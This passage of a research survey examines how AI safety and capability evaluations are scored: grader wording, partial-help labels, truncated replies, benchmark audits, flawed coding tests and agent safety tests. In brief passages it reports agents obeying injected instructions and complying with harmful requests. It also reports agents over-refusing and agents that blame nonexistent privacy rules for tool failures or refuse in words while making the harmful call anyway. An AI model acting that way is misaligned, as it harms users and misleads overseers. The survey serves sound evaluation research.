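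The swing reached 39.6 points for copyright requests, such as reproducing a protected text, but only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and zero for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points. The headline figure of 24 points therefore probably overstates how much wording matters for the most dangerous requests.

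DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, but the ranking of some models with closer rates changed with the prompt. GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet under all six claim-by-claim prompts. Under the six prompts that had the grader judge the reply as a whole, the two models were within two points of each other, and Sonnet looked less safe under two of them. Zhang collected no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt's results are right.

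Chen and colleagues, who measured the effect of forced harmful choices, guarded against this problem by grading every reply with three differently worded prompts and having people settle any disagreement. They report high agreement between the three sets of grades, with a kappa of about 0.88. Wording may have mattered less partly because their requests covered topics such as fraud, violence and surveillance, but had no copyright category.

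### Partial help and yes/no labels

Many replies fall between a clean refusal and full help, and researchers classify them differently. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a comparison of refusals in English and Somali, counts partial help as compliance. The study of door-in-the-face requests groups partial replies with refusals. Its author labelled 58 of the 100 sampled replies as refusals, 34 as compliance and eight as partial. Counting the partial replies as compliance would raise the compliance rate in that sample from 34% to 42%.

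Some borderline replies cause less dispute. *SomaliBench Eval* and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) both count a disclaimer followed by real instructions as compliance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also counts a reply as a refusal if it stays on the harmful topic but leaves out details someone could act on.

A yes/no refusal label also doesn't distinguish safe compliance from unsafe compliance. A model can answer a hateful question safely by correcting its premise, for example. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) used three labels instead: refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. They tested 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. On one of these, OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B both refused less than 1% of harmless requests, but Qwen complied unsafely with 0.16% of toxic requests and DeepSeek with 29.7%. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of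 the harmless requests and still complied unsafely with 11.7% of the toxic ones. Across the models, the refusal rate on harmless requests was almost uncorrelated with the rate of unsafe compliance on toxic ones.

Two model graders, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, labelled all the replies. The refusal rates they measured for harmless requests had a correlation of 0.990, but their rates of unsafe compliance had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama-3.1-8B, the unsafe compliance rate was 0.11% under one grader and 1.12% under the other. The graders disagreed mostly on replies with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a warning before the answer. None of the three labels covers partial help, so each grader had to assign such replies a label that didn't fit.

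Al Hasan and Biswas also had one author check 50 disagreements. The author reportedly agreed with the Llama grader on 47 and with the Qwen grader on 41. A human label can't match both graders when they disagree, so these counts can't both come from 50 true disagreements. They are weak evidence for preferring either grader.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) asks separately whether a reply declines and whether it supplies useful content for the harmful purpose. A reply that apologises and then helps can get "yes" to both. This records mixed replies better than forcing a choice between the two, but evaluators still have to decide how much content counts as useful.

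*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that help with a harmful activity may need to be correct and actionable to cause harm, while a harassing message can do harm simply by existing. A safety classifier can miss this second kind of harm. In an example from *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a model translated a text that praised smoking and dismissed talk of its dangers. One classifier labelled the translation safe and another labelled it unsafe.

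When a grader rates harm on a scale, someone still has to choose the score at which a response counts as harmful. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o rate harm from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above but 1.3% when they counted only 5.

### Replies that are cut off or empty

Most evaluations limit reply length, which can distort both kinds of label. A reply cut off before the model reaches an answer is neither a refusal nor compliance. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) labels such replies "unfinished". An unmodified model refused five of 100 harmless prompts and ran out of tokens on 21 more. Counting everything except compliance as a refusal would have given a false-refusal rate of 26% instead of 5%.

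A short token limit can also hide harm that comes after a disclaimer. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested a defence against attacks and measured rates of harmful replies with a limit of 64 tokens. When the researchers raised the limit to 256, the defended model's rates rose because it went on to help after its opening disclaimer.

Reply length has an additional effect in diffusion language models, which fill in a reply of a preset length instead of writing it from left to right. In *TrustLDM* (2026), the average harmful rate for one type of prompt rose from 7% with 128 tokens to 36% with 256. A longer preset length changes the whole reply, so the increase can't be explained only by harmful text that the shorter length cut off.

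*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* used a phrase-based detector that examined only the first 400 characters of each reply. The trained models hit a 200-token limit on 70% of harmless prompts. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens changed none of the refusal labels, which is unsurprising because the detector never examined the added text. The paper therefore does not treat this check as evidence about whether the replies were complete, helpful or harmful.

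Phrase matching counts incoherent replies as help because they contain no refusal. By contrast, the rubric in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) counts incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical answers as safe, so an intervention that breaks a model would look like a safety improvement. The study reports about 94% agreement with people, but that figure doesn't show whether the rule is sensible. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that its refusal grader worked well on ordinary replies but failed on replies without any content, so a good average can hide such failures.

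### Graders that give no usable label

A model grader may itself refuse or return a verdict that the software cannot read. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Brazilian language model, used Claude to grade a Portuguese benchmark. Claude declined to score two of the six safety questions, whichever model had answered them. The safety score was therefore based on four questions, but the original report did not mention this. In *SomaliBench Eval*, a Claude grader declined to label 34 of 800 replies (4.25%), and a person labelled them instead.

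Evaluators can safely leave out missing labels only if the labels are missing for reasons unrelated to harm. The labelling model described earlier gave eight invalid responses, all to harmful prompts about self-harm, but returned valid labels for all 19 self-harm prompts that only looked risky. It was labelling prompts, not replies to them, but a harm grader could fail in the same way.

Suppose it did, and the tested model gave harmful help on 11 of the 22 harmful self-harm prompts, including the eight that had no label, and on none of the other 178 prompts.

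| Treatment of the eight missing labels | Harmful rate, self-harm prompts | Harmful rate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| People read and label them | 50% | 5.5% |
| Counted as safe | 14% | 1.5% |
| Left out of the total | 21% | 1.6% |

Counting the missing labels as safe hides most of the harm, and leaving them out is hardly better. The example assumes the worst case, in which all eight unlabeled replies are harmful. If all eight were harmless, counting them as safe would be correct, but an evaluator can't know this without reading them.

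Forcing a grader to return a permitted label avoids unreadable verdicts but can hide that a reply was hard to grade. Al Hasan and Biswas restricted their graders to the three labels, so a grader had no label for an unclear reply.

### Clear cases, borderline cases and rare harm

The main argument for model graders is that people can't label replies at the scale some studies need. Al Hasan and Biswas needed about 14.3 million labels for 7.1 million replies. Good graders also agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, GPT-4o agreed with the final human labels more often than the two annotators had initially agreed with each other. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 between a model grader and a person who labelled 185 replies for unsafe compliance without seeing the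 grader's labels. That sample deliberately included many unsafe replies, which makes it a better test than a sample of mostly refusals.

The best of the eight graders in the study by Wan and colleagues was also a model grader, GPT-4o with explicit criteria and a yes/no answer, which reached a kappa of 0.81. But most of the replies were easy to grade. All eight graders called 918 of the 1,040 replies harmless and ten harmful. The choice of grader therefore affected the verdict on only 112 replies, but these included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator considered harmful.

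Overall agreement hides this when harm is rare. OpenAI Moderation matched the human label on 92% of those replies, but its kappa was only 0.21. A grader that called every reply harmless would have matched 95% of the labels without finding any harm. The same can happen when harmless replies are rare. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model grader with two experts on 100 counselling dialogues from a benchmark of unsafe behaviour. Raw agreement was 78% to 87%, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39.

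The same grader can also underestimate harm when harmful replies are common and overestimate it when they are rare. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared its model grader with two experts' labels on 270 replies. The grader missed 26 harmful replies and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones, so the study treats its attack success rates as lower bounds. That is reasonable for this sample, in which about 195 replies were harmful. But the grader missed about 13% of the harmful replies and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. By the misclassification formula, a grader with these error rates would report a harmful reply rate of about 17% for a safer model whose true rate was 5%.

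In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested graders on borderline cases. They attacked four open-weight models and collected human labels for 6,642 replies that a StrongREJECT grader had flagged as harmful. The human labelers judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other graders were right only slightly more than half the time. For some requests, nearly all the graders agreed on the wrong label, so adding more graders does not guarantee a better one.

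One grader had already flagged every reply in the sample, so the sample leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to label, and any harm that grader missed. The result therefore does not show that graders perform at chance on ordinary replies. But attackers who try thousands of variations and keep whatever a grader flags will collect replies like those in the sample. When Schwinn and colleagues corrected one comparison for false alarms, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

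Model graders are also more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). A high agreement rate on violent requests is therefore weak evidence that the same grader will be reliable on financial ones.

Large differences in harm are easier to detect. Wan and colleagues compared GCG with an attack that removes the refusal direction from a model's activations. The second attack had a higher success rate under all eight graders, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

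## Audits of published benchmarks and agent tests

Even a perfect grader cannot assess an answer that the evaluation software loses before grading starts. Auditors look for such faults by running a published benchmark's code, reading the raw outputs and tracing implausible scores to their cause.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They ran ten models on 48,662 questions from 23 tasks, which included recalling security facts, rating the severity of software flaws and naming the group behind an attack. Two of the models were proprietary (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The other eight were open-weight, with four general-purpose models and four specialized for cybersecurity.

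The researchers first compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code on nine settings, such as the prompt template, token limit, stop sequence and denominator policy. Of the 72 combinations of benchmark and setting, the documentation did not specify the setting in 36, and in another eight the documentation and the released files contradicted each other or themselves. Anyone who repeats these tests from the documentation alone has to guess more than half of the settings.

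They then varied one setting at a time where they could, re-scoring outputs to test extraction and denominator rules and regenerating them to test prompts and generation settings. When they could not isolate a setting, they compared the affected model with the median of the unaffected models, which is weaker evidence because the models may also differ in ability.

The audit identified 15 kinds of fault. Berriche and colleagues checked each benchmark for all 15 and found 34 of the 120 possible combinations of benchmark and fault, with at least two faults in each benchmark.

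### Answers that never reached the extractor

The largest effect of a generation setting came from a stop sequence in RedSage-Bench. The benchmark's code ends each reply at the first line break, which suits a model that writes only a letter. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and the first line break came inside that reasoning, so the extractor received empty text and the model scored 0.0%. Its score rose to 85.9% when the researchers removed the stop sequence, let the reasoning finish and deleted it before extraction. They also raised the token limit from 100 to 2,048, so the 85.9-point gain reflects all of these changes, not just the removal of the stop sequence.

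GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on SecEval because the evaluation code graded error messages as answers. The benchmark limits each reply to five tokens, enough for a few letters. The Azure service that hosted the model required a limit of at least 16, so it rejected all 2,189 requests. The code saved the error messages as replies, and the extractor searched them for the letters A to D. A few of the letters it found happened to match the answer key. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

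A third fault came from CyberMetric's prompt, which specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 often copied the X, sometimes repeating it until it ran out of tokens, and scored 4.0%. Foundation-Sec, a specialist model, returned nothing for 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%. The median for unaffected models was 91.9%. Under the audit's standardised settings, which include a prompt without the placeholder, Gemma-4 scored 95.2% and Foundation-Sec scored 85.2%.

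These three faults are hard to repair afterwards because the stored outputs contain no answer. Other faults left the answer in the output. RedSage-Bench, for example, publishes three extraction rules without specifying which one is official. Primus-Merged, another specialist model, scored 0.3% under the rule that requires the reply to consist only of the correct letter and 80.0% under the rule that requires the reply to start with it, because the model usually gave the letter first and then kept writing.

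### Two valid answers in a thousand

In one CTI-Bench task, the model has to match a software flaw to a numbered category of weakness. Gemma-4 produced only two readable answers to the task's 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark's code leaves unreadable answers out of the denominator, so it reported an accuracy of 100%. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the accuracy is 0.2%.

Neither figure is a good estimate of Gemma-4's knowledge. The table compares the scores under both denominator policies with the score from the standardised run, in which Berriche and colleagues collected new replies and evaluated them with a grader model.

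| Task and model | Unreadable answers left out | Unreadable answers count as wrong | Standardised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTI-Bench weakness categories, Gemma-4 | 100.0% | 0.2% | 70.9% |
| SECURE weakness questions, Primus-Nemotron | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| CTI-Bench multiple choice, Gemma-4 | 52.9% | 12.9% | 74.4% |
| CTI-Bench multiple choice, Primus-Merged | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

Berriche and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong in their own pipeline. This prevents absurd results, such as a perfect score based on two readable answers, but in all four rows it gave a figure further from the standardised score than excluding unreadable answers did. The stricter denominator therefore does not fix a test in which most answers are unreadable. Reporting the rate of invalid responses would at least show readers that both percentages are nearly meaningless.

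The same problem affected nine of the ten models on an AthenaBench task in which models rate the severity of software flaws. Keeping the unreadable answers and giving them the worst possible rating lowered the scores by a median of 55.9 points.

### Written answers against token probabilities

On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% when a rule extracted its written answers and 86.6% with token-probability scoring. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with rule extraction (without the faulty stop sequence) and 59.2% with token-probability scoring. Qwen3.6 therefore led by 40 points under the first method and trailed by 27 under the second. In the standardised run, both models averaged about 87% over the benchmark's five tasks, so each method scored one of two about equally good models far too low.

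For the other six open-weight models, the two methods differed by at most about five points. Agreement between the two methods does not prove that a score is right, however. GPT-OSS scored 25.5% in writing and 26.7% by token probability, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it averaged about 85% in the standardised run.

### Changes in the ranking

Standardising the settings changed the rank of nine of the ten models by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose three to seven places on each of the eight benchmarks.

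The clearest reversal occurred on MMLU-CS, 100 computer security questions from the MMLU exam. Three of the four specialist models took the first three places under the original settings, which would suggest that specialist training works. Under the standardised settings, the four came sixth, eighth, ninth and tenth. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.47 on MMLU-CS, 0.03 on SecEval, and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks.

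To check whether the new grader caused these changes, Berriche and colleagues applied one fixed extraction rule to the old and the new replies. On five of the eight benchmarks, the new replies changed the model rankings more than the new grader did. They also resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every ranking shift of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples.

GPT-5.4, the exception among the ten models, shows no change of rank on SecEval in the published table, which fits its repaired score of 81.4%. If the ranking had used the 0.3% from the error messages, GPT-5.4 would have climbed from last place to first.

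### How far to trust the audit

The headline figures are maximums, and several apply to only one model. The stop sequence, the token limit and a mismatch in sampling randomness each affected one of the ten models. Differences between extraction rules affected eight, but by a median of only 1.3 points. A pipeline can work well for most models and fail completely for one, so no standard correction is possible.

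Berriche and colleagues present their standardised pipeline as a diagnostic tool, not as the correct way to score. They name four choices that others could reasonably make differently: the extraction method, the denominator, whether to give partial credit, and whether to score written answers or token probabilities. Some of the "original" scores also depend on their reconstruction of the evaluation setup. SecBench, for example, came without a prompt, an extractor or a token limit, so they supplied all three.

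GPT-5.4, one of the ten models under test, was also the grader. As a check for favouritism, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the stored outputs of the nine models other than GPT-5.4 on 22 of the tasks. The two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. People confirmed all 80 verdicts in a random sample and 113 of 120 in a sample of difficult cases. The audit did not repeat the generation runs, so it does not measure how much scores vary by chance from one run to the next.

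None of the 15 faults involves refusals, and the researchers had turned off the providers' content filters for the two proprietary models. The audit is therefore more relevant to tests of dangerous knowledge than to tests of willingness to help.

Standardisation raised the ten models' average score on every benchmark, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points. The faults mostly made models seem less capable than they were, so a developer who used such a pipeline to judge a model's knowledge of cyberattacks would usually underestimate it.

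### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI has documented similar faults in SWE-bench, which gives a model a real bug report and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. In 2024, OpenAI adapted the benchmark for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. It already knew that some tests rejected correct solutions, and hired engineers to select 500 better problems, known as SWE-bench Verified.

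Selecting problems for SWE-bench Verified did not eliminate flawed tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced details that the task did not require. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. The tests for one such problem covered three bugs, although its description covered only one.

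Even if all the unaudited problems are sound, about 16% of the full set of 500 are flawed. These flaws should have limited scores, but models had also seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, apparently memorized from the software's release history. Because the flawed problems lowered scores and the exposure in training raised them, a plausible total score did not show that the test was sound.

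OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

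The best models passed 80.3% of these tasks, or about 587. At most 531 tasks were sound by the first count, so models must have passed at least 56 broken ones. This is possible because some tests accepted incomplete solutions. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a way to detect such false passes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had people judge whether a project could accept an agent's code without much extra work, and compared their verdicts with the automatic scores.

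Fixed tests can also penalise a solution that is better than expected. For example, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a customer-service test, in a way the test had not allowed for.

### Faults in the service that runs the model

Evaluators often reach a model through a company that hosts it, and the choice of host can change the score. When Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else constant, every model's score varied by host. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or truncated replies, or enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all gave the same result.

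To compare hosts, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times, then scored any that still failed as wrong answers. It says it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. An evaluator who applied the same rule without noticing the errors would count a busy server's failures as the model's wrong answers. The hosts also handled GLM-4.6, a recent model, noticeably worse than an established one. This is a problem for safety testing because evaluators most want to test models when they are new.

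Scores on agent tests also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. According to Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computers running the test can also move a coding score by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the leading models.

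### When failure looks like safety

A failed attempt lowers the score in a test of ability, but it can improve the score in an agent safety test, because an agent that fails to act does no harm. In the simplest case, an agent tries to send a stolen password to an attacker but leaves a bracket out of the tool call, so the software cannot execute the call and no harmful action appears in the log.

*InjecAgent* (2024) tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. It was early to account for invalid outputs, reporting one attack success rate over all outputs and another over valid outputs only.

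Suppose two agents each face 100 hidden instructions.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out the malicious instruction | 20 | 24 |
| Acts validly without carrying it out | 20 | 72 |
| Produces a malformed call | 60 | 4 |
| Attack success rate, all outputs | 20% | 24% |
| Attack success rate, valid outputs only | 50% | 25% |

Agent A looks slightly safer than agent B when all outputs are counted, but twice as vulnerable when only valid outputs are counted. The first rate describes the harm these agents would do today with this software. The second better predicts what would happen if a developer fixed the formatting, but it assumes that the malformed calls resembled the valid ones. Without that assumption, agent A's rate after the fix could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and agent B's anywhere from 24% to 28%. Reading the malformed calls could narrow these ranges, because a broken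 call often still shows what the agent was trying to do.

Newer tests distinguish more outcomes. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents that operate smartphones. It used 700 moments when the next tap decides whether the user is harmed, such as when a payment page appears while the agent is trying to download a song. The agent can take the safe action, take the unsafe one or do nothing useful, which includes malformed actions and taps in the wrong place. The table shows results for five of the agents on the 684 cases that software could score.

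| Agent | Unsafe action | Safe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 9.5% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 24.6% | 37.3% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 34.8% | 15.9% | 49.3% | 31.4% |

A test that counted only harm would rank AutoGLM just above Gemini, with 90.5% harmless outcomes against 89.6%, even though Gemini chose the safe action more than three times as often.

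An experiment by Tang and colleagues supports the view that the third category mostly reflects inability. When they withheld the screenshots on a subset of 200 cases, useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0% on average and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the agents appeared safer when they had less information.

The category also includes some sensible behaviour that the answer key did not cover. In 98 of its 2,390 cases, the agent asked the user what to do. Counting all 98 as safe raised each agent's safe-action rate by at most 4.8 points and did not change the ranking. The researchers checked only this kind of alternative, and all the screens came from Chinese Android phones.

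Coding agents show the same effect. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 716 tasks in isolated software projects that contained hazards, such as a hidden malicious instruction or a note that a database was in live use. It judged safety mainly by the commands each agent ran and the changes it made. Its harm rate excluded runs that failed because the agent was incapable, so agents got no credit for failing.

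Excluding runs in which the model was incapable, GPT-5.4 caused harm in 63.9% of runs and DeepSeek-V3 in 72.4%. The excluded runs made up 17.6% of GPT-5.4's total and 26.1% of DeepSeek-V3's. If they counted as harmless, both models would have a harm rate of about 53%, and the difference of more than eight points would nearly disappear.

The choice of scaffold could also make agents look safer than they were. Hu and colleagues repeated 100 tasks with three different scaffolds. The average share of incapable runs was 11.3% with their own scaffold and 22.1% and 20.9% with the other two, while the share of safe outcomes stayed at about 26%. Counted over all runs, changing the scaffold would have lowered the harm rate from about 63% to 53% without making the agents more careful. With incapable runs excluded, the rate fell only from 70.5% to about 68%.

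Their "incapable" label also covers unnecessary refusals, where the agent declined even though there was a safe way to do the task. This stops an agent from earning credit by refusing everything, but it merges excessive caution with lack of skill. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports task success, unsafe behaviour and over-refusal separately, and it counts a failure as over-refusal only if the log shows that the agent misjudged a question of safety or permission. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses one grader prompt for unsafe actions, which allows the label "ambiguous", and another for refusals, which separates justified refusals from excessive ones.

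A grader cannot reliably classify an agent's failures from the agent's explanation alone. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) examines silent tool failures, in which a tool reports success but returns no data. Some agents then tell the user that a privacy rule or a missing authorisation prevents them from answering, although no such rule exists. A grader that reads only the reply would record the broken tool as a safety refusal. Agents also sometimes refuse in words but make the harmful tool call anyway. To tell these cases apart, a grader needs the tool calls, what the tools returned and the rules the agent received.

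### Evaluations that nobody has audited

Audits cannot show how common such faults are overall, because auditors do not choose their material at random. OpenAI reviewed the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems. Berriche and colleagues checked 998 questions on which at least half of the models had agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Using an automated search of authoritative sources, they found the key wrong in 238. That 23.8% applies only to questions with such disagreement, and the share of wrong keys in the benchmarks as a whole remains unknown.

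Outside auditors need the questions, the code and preferably the raw outputs. Developers keep many tests of dangerous capabilities private, partly to keep them out of training data. Staff may check these tests more carefully than academics check a public benchmark, since release decisions depend on the results, but they may also miss faults that outsiders would have caught. Public audits cannot show which is more common.

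The faults that auditors find are probably the conspicuous ones. People tend to check the logs when a capable model scores 0% or when a model scores 100% on a hard task. A parsing error that lowers one model's score by four points looks like a small difference in ability, so nobody has a reason to investigate it.

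## Which evaluation practices work, and what they cost

Evaluators already have remedies for most of these problems. Some require only an extra sentence in the published results, while others require thousands of human labels or several runs of the same test. The choice of remedy also depends on what the test measures, because a practice that improves a test of knowledge can distort a test of refusals.

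### Answering freely and formatting afterwards

The best-supported practice is to let the model reason and answer in its own words, then convert the answer to the required format. Fan, Ray, and Lee and colleagues all found that this usually recovers the accuracy lost when the model has to answer in a required format. It also allows the model to refuse, and the formatting step can record that answer as a refusal.

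The formatting step usually takes a second model call, so a test with 100,000 replies needs 100,000 extra calls. A small model can often handle them, but it adds its own errors. It may correct the first model's mistake, pick an option when the first model picked none, or turn a refusal into an answer.

These risks are smaller when the second model has a narrow task. Kartáč and colleagues used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to find one kind of value in each reply, such as a price or a departure time. A program then compared that value with the right answer. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026), a test of formal logic, gave its extractor more freedom. GPT-4o could tidy up the notation of a formula, but a theorem prover decided whether the formula was right.

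In the standardised pipeline of Berriche and colleagues, one call to a grader model both extracts the answer and compares it with the answer key. This saves a step, and the grader can recognise when two names refer to the same hacker group. However, a grader given the right answer may be more likely to find it in an ambiguous reply.

A lenient pipeline can also hide a real weakness. Suppose a product needs valid JSON, but the model adds chatty remarks around the JSON in half of its replies. A pipeline that credits every readable answer would give this model full marks, although the product's software would reject half of the replies. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark for format compliance would need a different rule from theirs. An evaluator who cares about both content and format can run the test once in the product's format, then report the share of replies with the right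 content and the share that the product's software can read.

### Escape options

If a test needs a fixed format, adding an escape option is the easiest way to let models refuse or abstain. This removed most of the measured harm for five of the six models in Chen and colleagues' forced-choice test. It does little for models that don't select the option, such as the five open-weight models that Usman tested with constrained decoding, which still fabricated in every trial.

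Evaluators therefore need to measure how often models use the option to abstain, and to include test items that show whether they use it correctly. With Usman's support tickets, for example, the model should have answered when a ticket had a transcript and abstained when it didn't. A model that abstains in both cases, or answers in both, is not showing good judgement.

The main objection to an escape option is that it changes what the test measures by presenting declining as acceptable. In the study by Góral and colleagues, merely warning Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the right answer might be missing made it far more likely to reject both options. A refusal rate measured with an escape option may therefore be too high for a product whose forms don't include one.

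In a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that knows the answer can lower its score by choosing the option to decline. Removing that option doesn't fully solve the problem, since forced answers can be unreliable too.

A reasonable compromise is to run the test with the option and repeat a random tenth of the items without it, which requires 10% more generation. If the two results agree, the option made little difference. If they disagree, the evaluator should publish both and say which is closer to the intended use.

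### Separate labels and a stated denominator

A single "no answer" label covers events with very different causes. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* separates refusals from abstentions and adds a third category, deferral, for cases where the system declines because a human official has to decide. It also recommends recording the kind of reply each prompt calls for before scoring, since some prompts call for a limited answer or a clarifying question.

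An extractor that looks only for an answer letter could call any of the following outcomes invalid.

| Label | What happened | How an evaluator can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declined for safety or policy reasons | Text of the reply, or a separate refusal signal |
| Abstention | The model declined because it lacked evidence or knowledge | Text of the reply, or use of the escape option |
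| Truncation | The reply reached the token limit | Stop reason returned with the reply |
| Extraction failure | The reply contains an answer that the rule missed | A person or a second extractor reads the reply |
| No answer | The model finished without answering or declining | A person or a second extractor reads the reply |
| Service error | The request failed | Error code |

The separate refusal signals in OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces make the first label easier to assign. The evaluation code still has to check the text, because a model can also refuse in an ordinary text field.

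Rabern and colleagues show what separate labels can reveal. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on 200,000 examples of two logic skills, then tested it on a third, deciding which of six conclusions follow from a set of premises. Its accuracy fell from 36.7% to 21.3%, mostly because the share of replies that selected any conclusion fell from 97.3% to 61.0%. Among the replies that did select one, accuracy was 37.7% before training and 35.0% after, so the overall score alone would have exaggerated any damage to the model's reasoning.

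The trained model kept using the answer format from its training tasks, and many of its replies never reached a conclusion. The 21.3% is still the right figure for someone who wants a working logic assistant. Researchers who study reasoning also need the other figures, though these would be misleading if the unanswered questions were the hardest ones.

Publishing the invalid-response rate and the denominator policy takes almost no effort. The policy should also cover grader failures. Berriche and colleagues exclude items for which the call to the grader model failed, since that is not the tested model's fault. In a safety test, excluding these items is valid only if the failures are unrelated to harm.

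Publishing the invalid-response rate helps readers spot an unreliable score but does not correct it. After a failure like Gemma-4's on CTI-Bench, the evaluator still has to change the pipeline and rerun the test.

### Stored outputs and settings

Keeping the raw outputs makes re-scoring possible. It is also cheap, because 100,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each take up only about 400 megabytes.

One task in the cybersecurity audit shows the benefit of scoring stored replies with more than one extraction rule. The prompt instructs the model to give a severity rating on the last line of its reply, but the benchmark's extractor takes the last rating anywhere in the reply. Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same stored replies. Among replies in which at least one rule found a rating, the results differed for 30.4% overall and for 96.5% of those from Primus-Merged.

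Stored text is much less useful without the settings that produced it. The CyberMetric paper specifies random sampling, but its released code uses the default sampling settings. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with one configuration and 57.2% with the other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's. They should also record the model version, the company that hosted the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts and the scoring rules.

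Evaluators can't recover an answer from stored outputs if a stop sequence or token limit cut it off. Stored outputs can also be hard to share, since logs from a test of dangerous capabilities may contain secret questions and harmful instructions. Developers who won't publish such logs can still keep them for an auditor.

### Several formats, including the one in use

Running an evaluation in more than one format shows whether the result depends on the format. On an AthenaBench task in which models identify attack techniques, Berriche and colleagues compared a plain prompt, a prompt with examples and a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Scores changed by up to 40 points depending on the prompt, with a median change of 7. This was partly because the extractor read only the last line, so it missed techniques that a model had named in its reasoning but left out of the final answer.

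Testing every item in four formats costs four times as much as testing in one. Testing every item in the main format and a random tenth of the items in the other three adds 30% to the cost of a single-format run. The smaller runs can detect a large effect, such as GPT-5.4-nano's collapse in XML, but would probably miss a difference of two or three points.

How to report the results depends on the purpose of the test. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the highest score across formats is the most relevant, because a malicious user can choose whichever format works best. But chance tends to inflate the highest of several scores. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of four formats and each run has 250 questions. If the chance errors are independent, the highest of the four scores will be about three percentage points too high on average.

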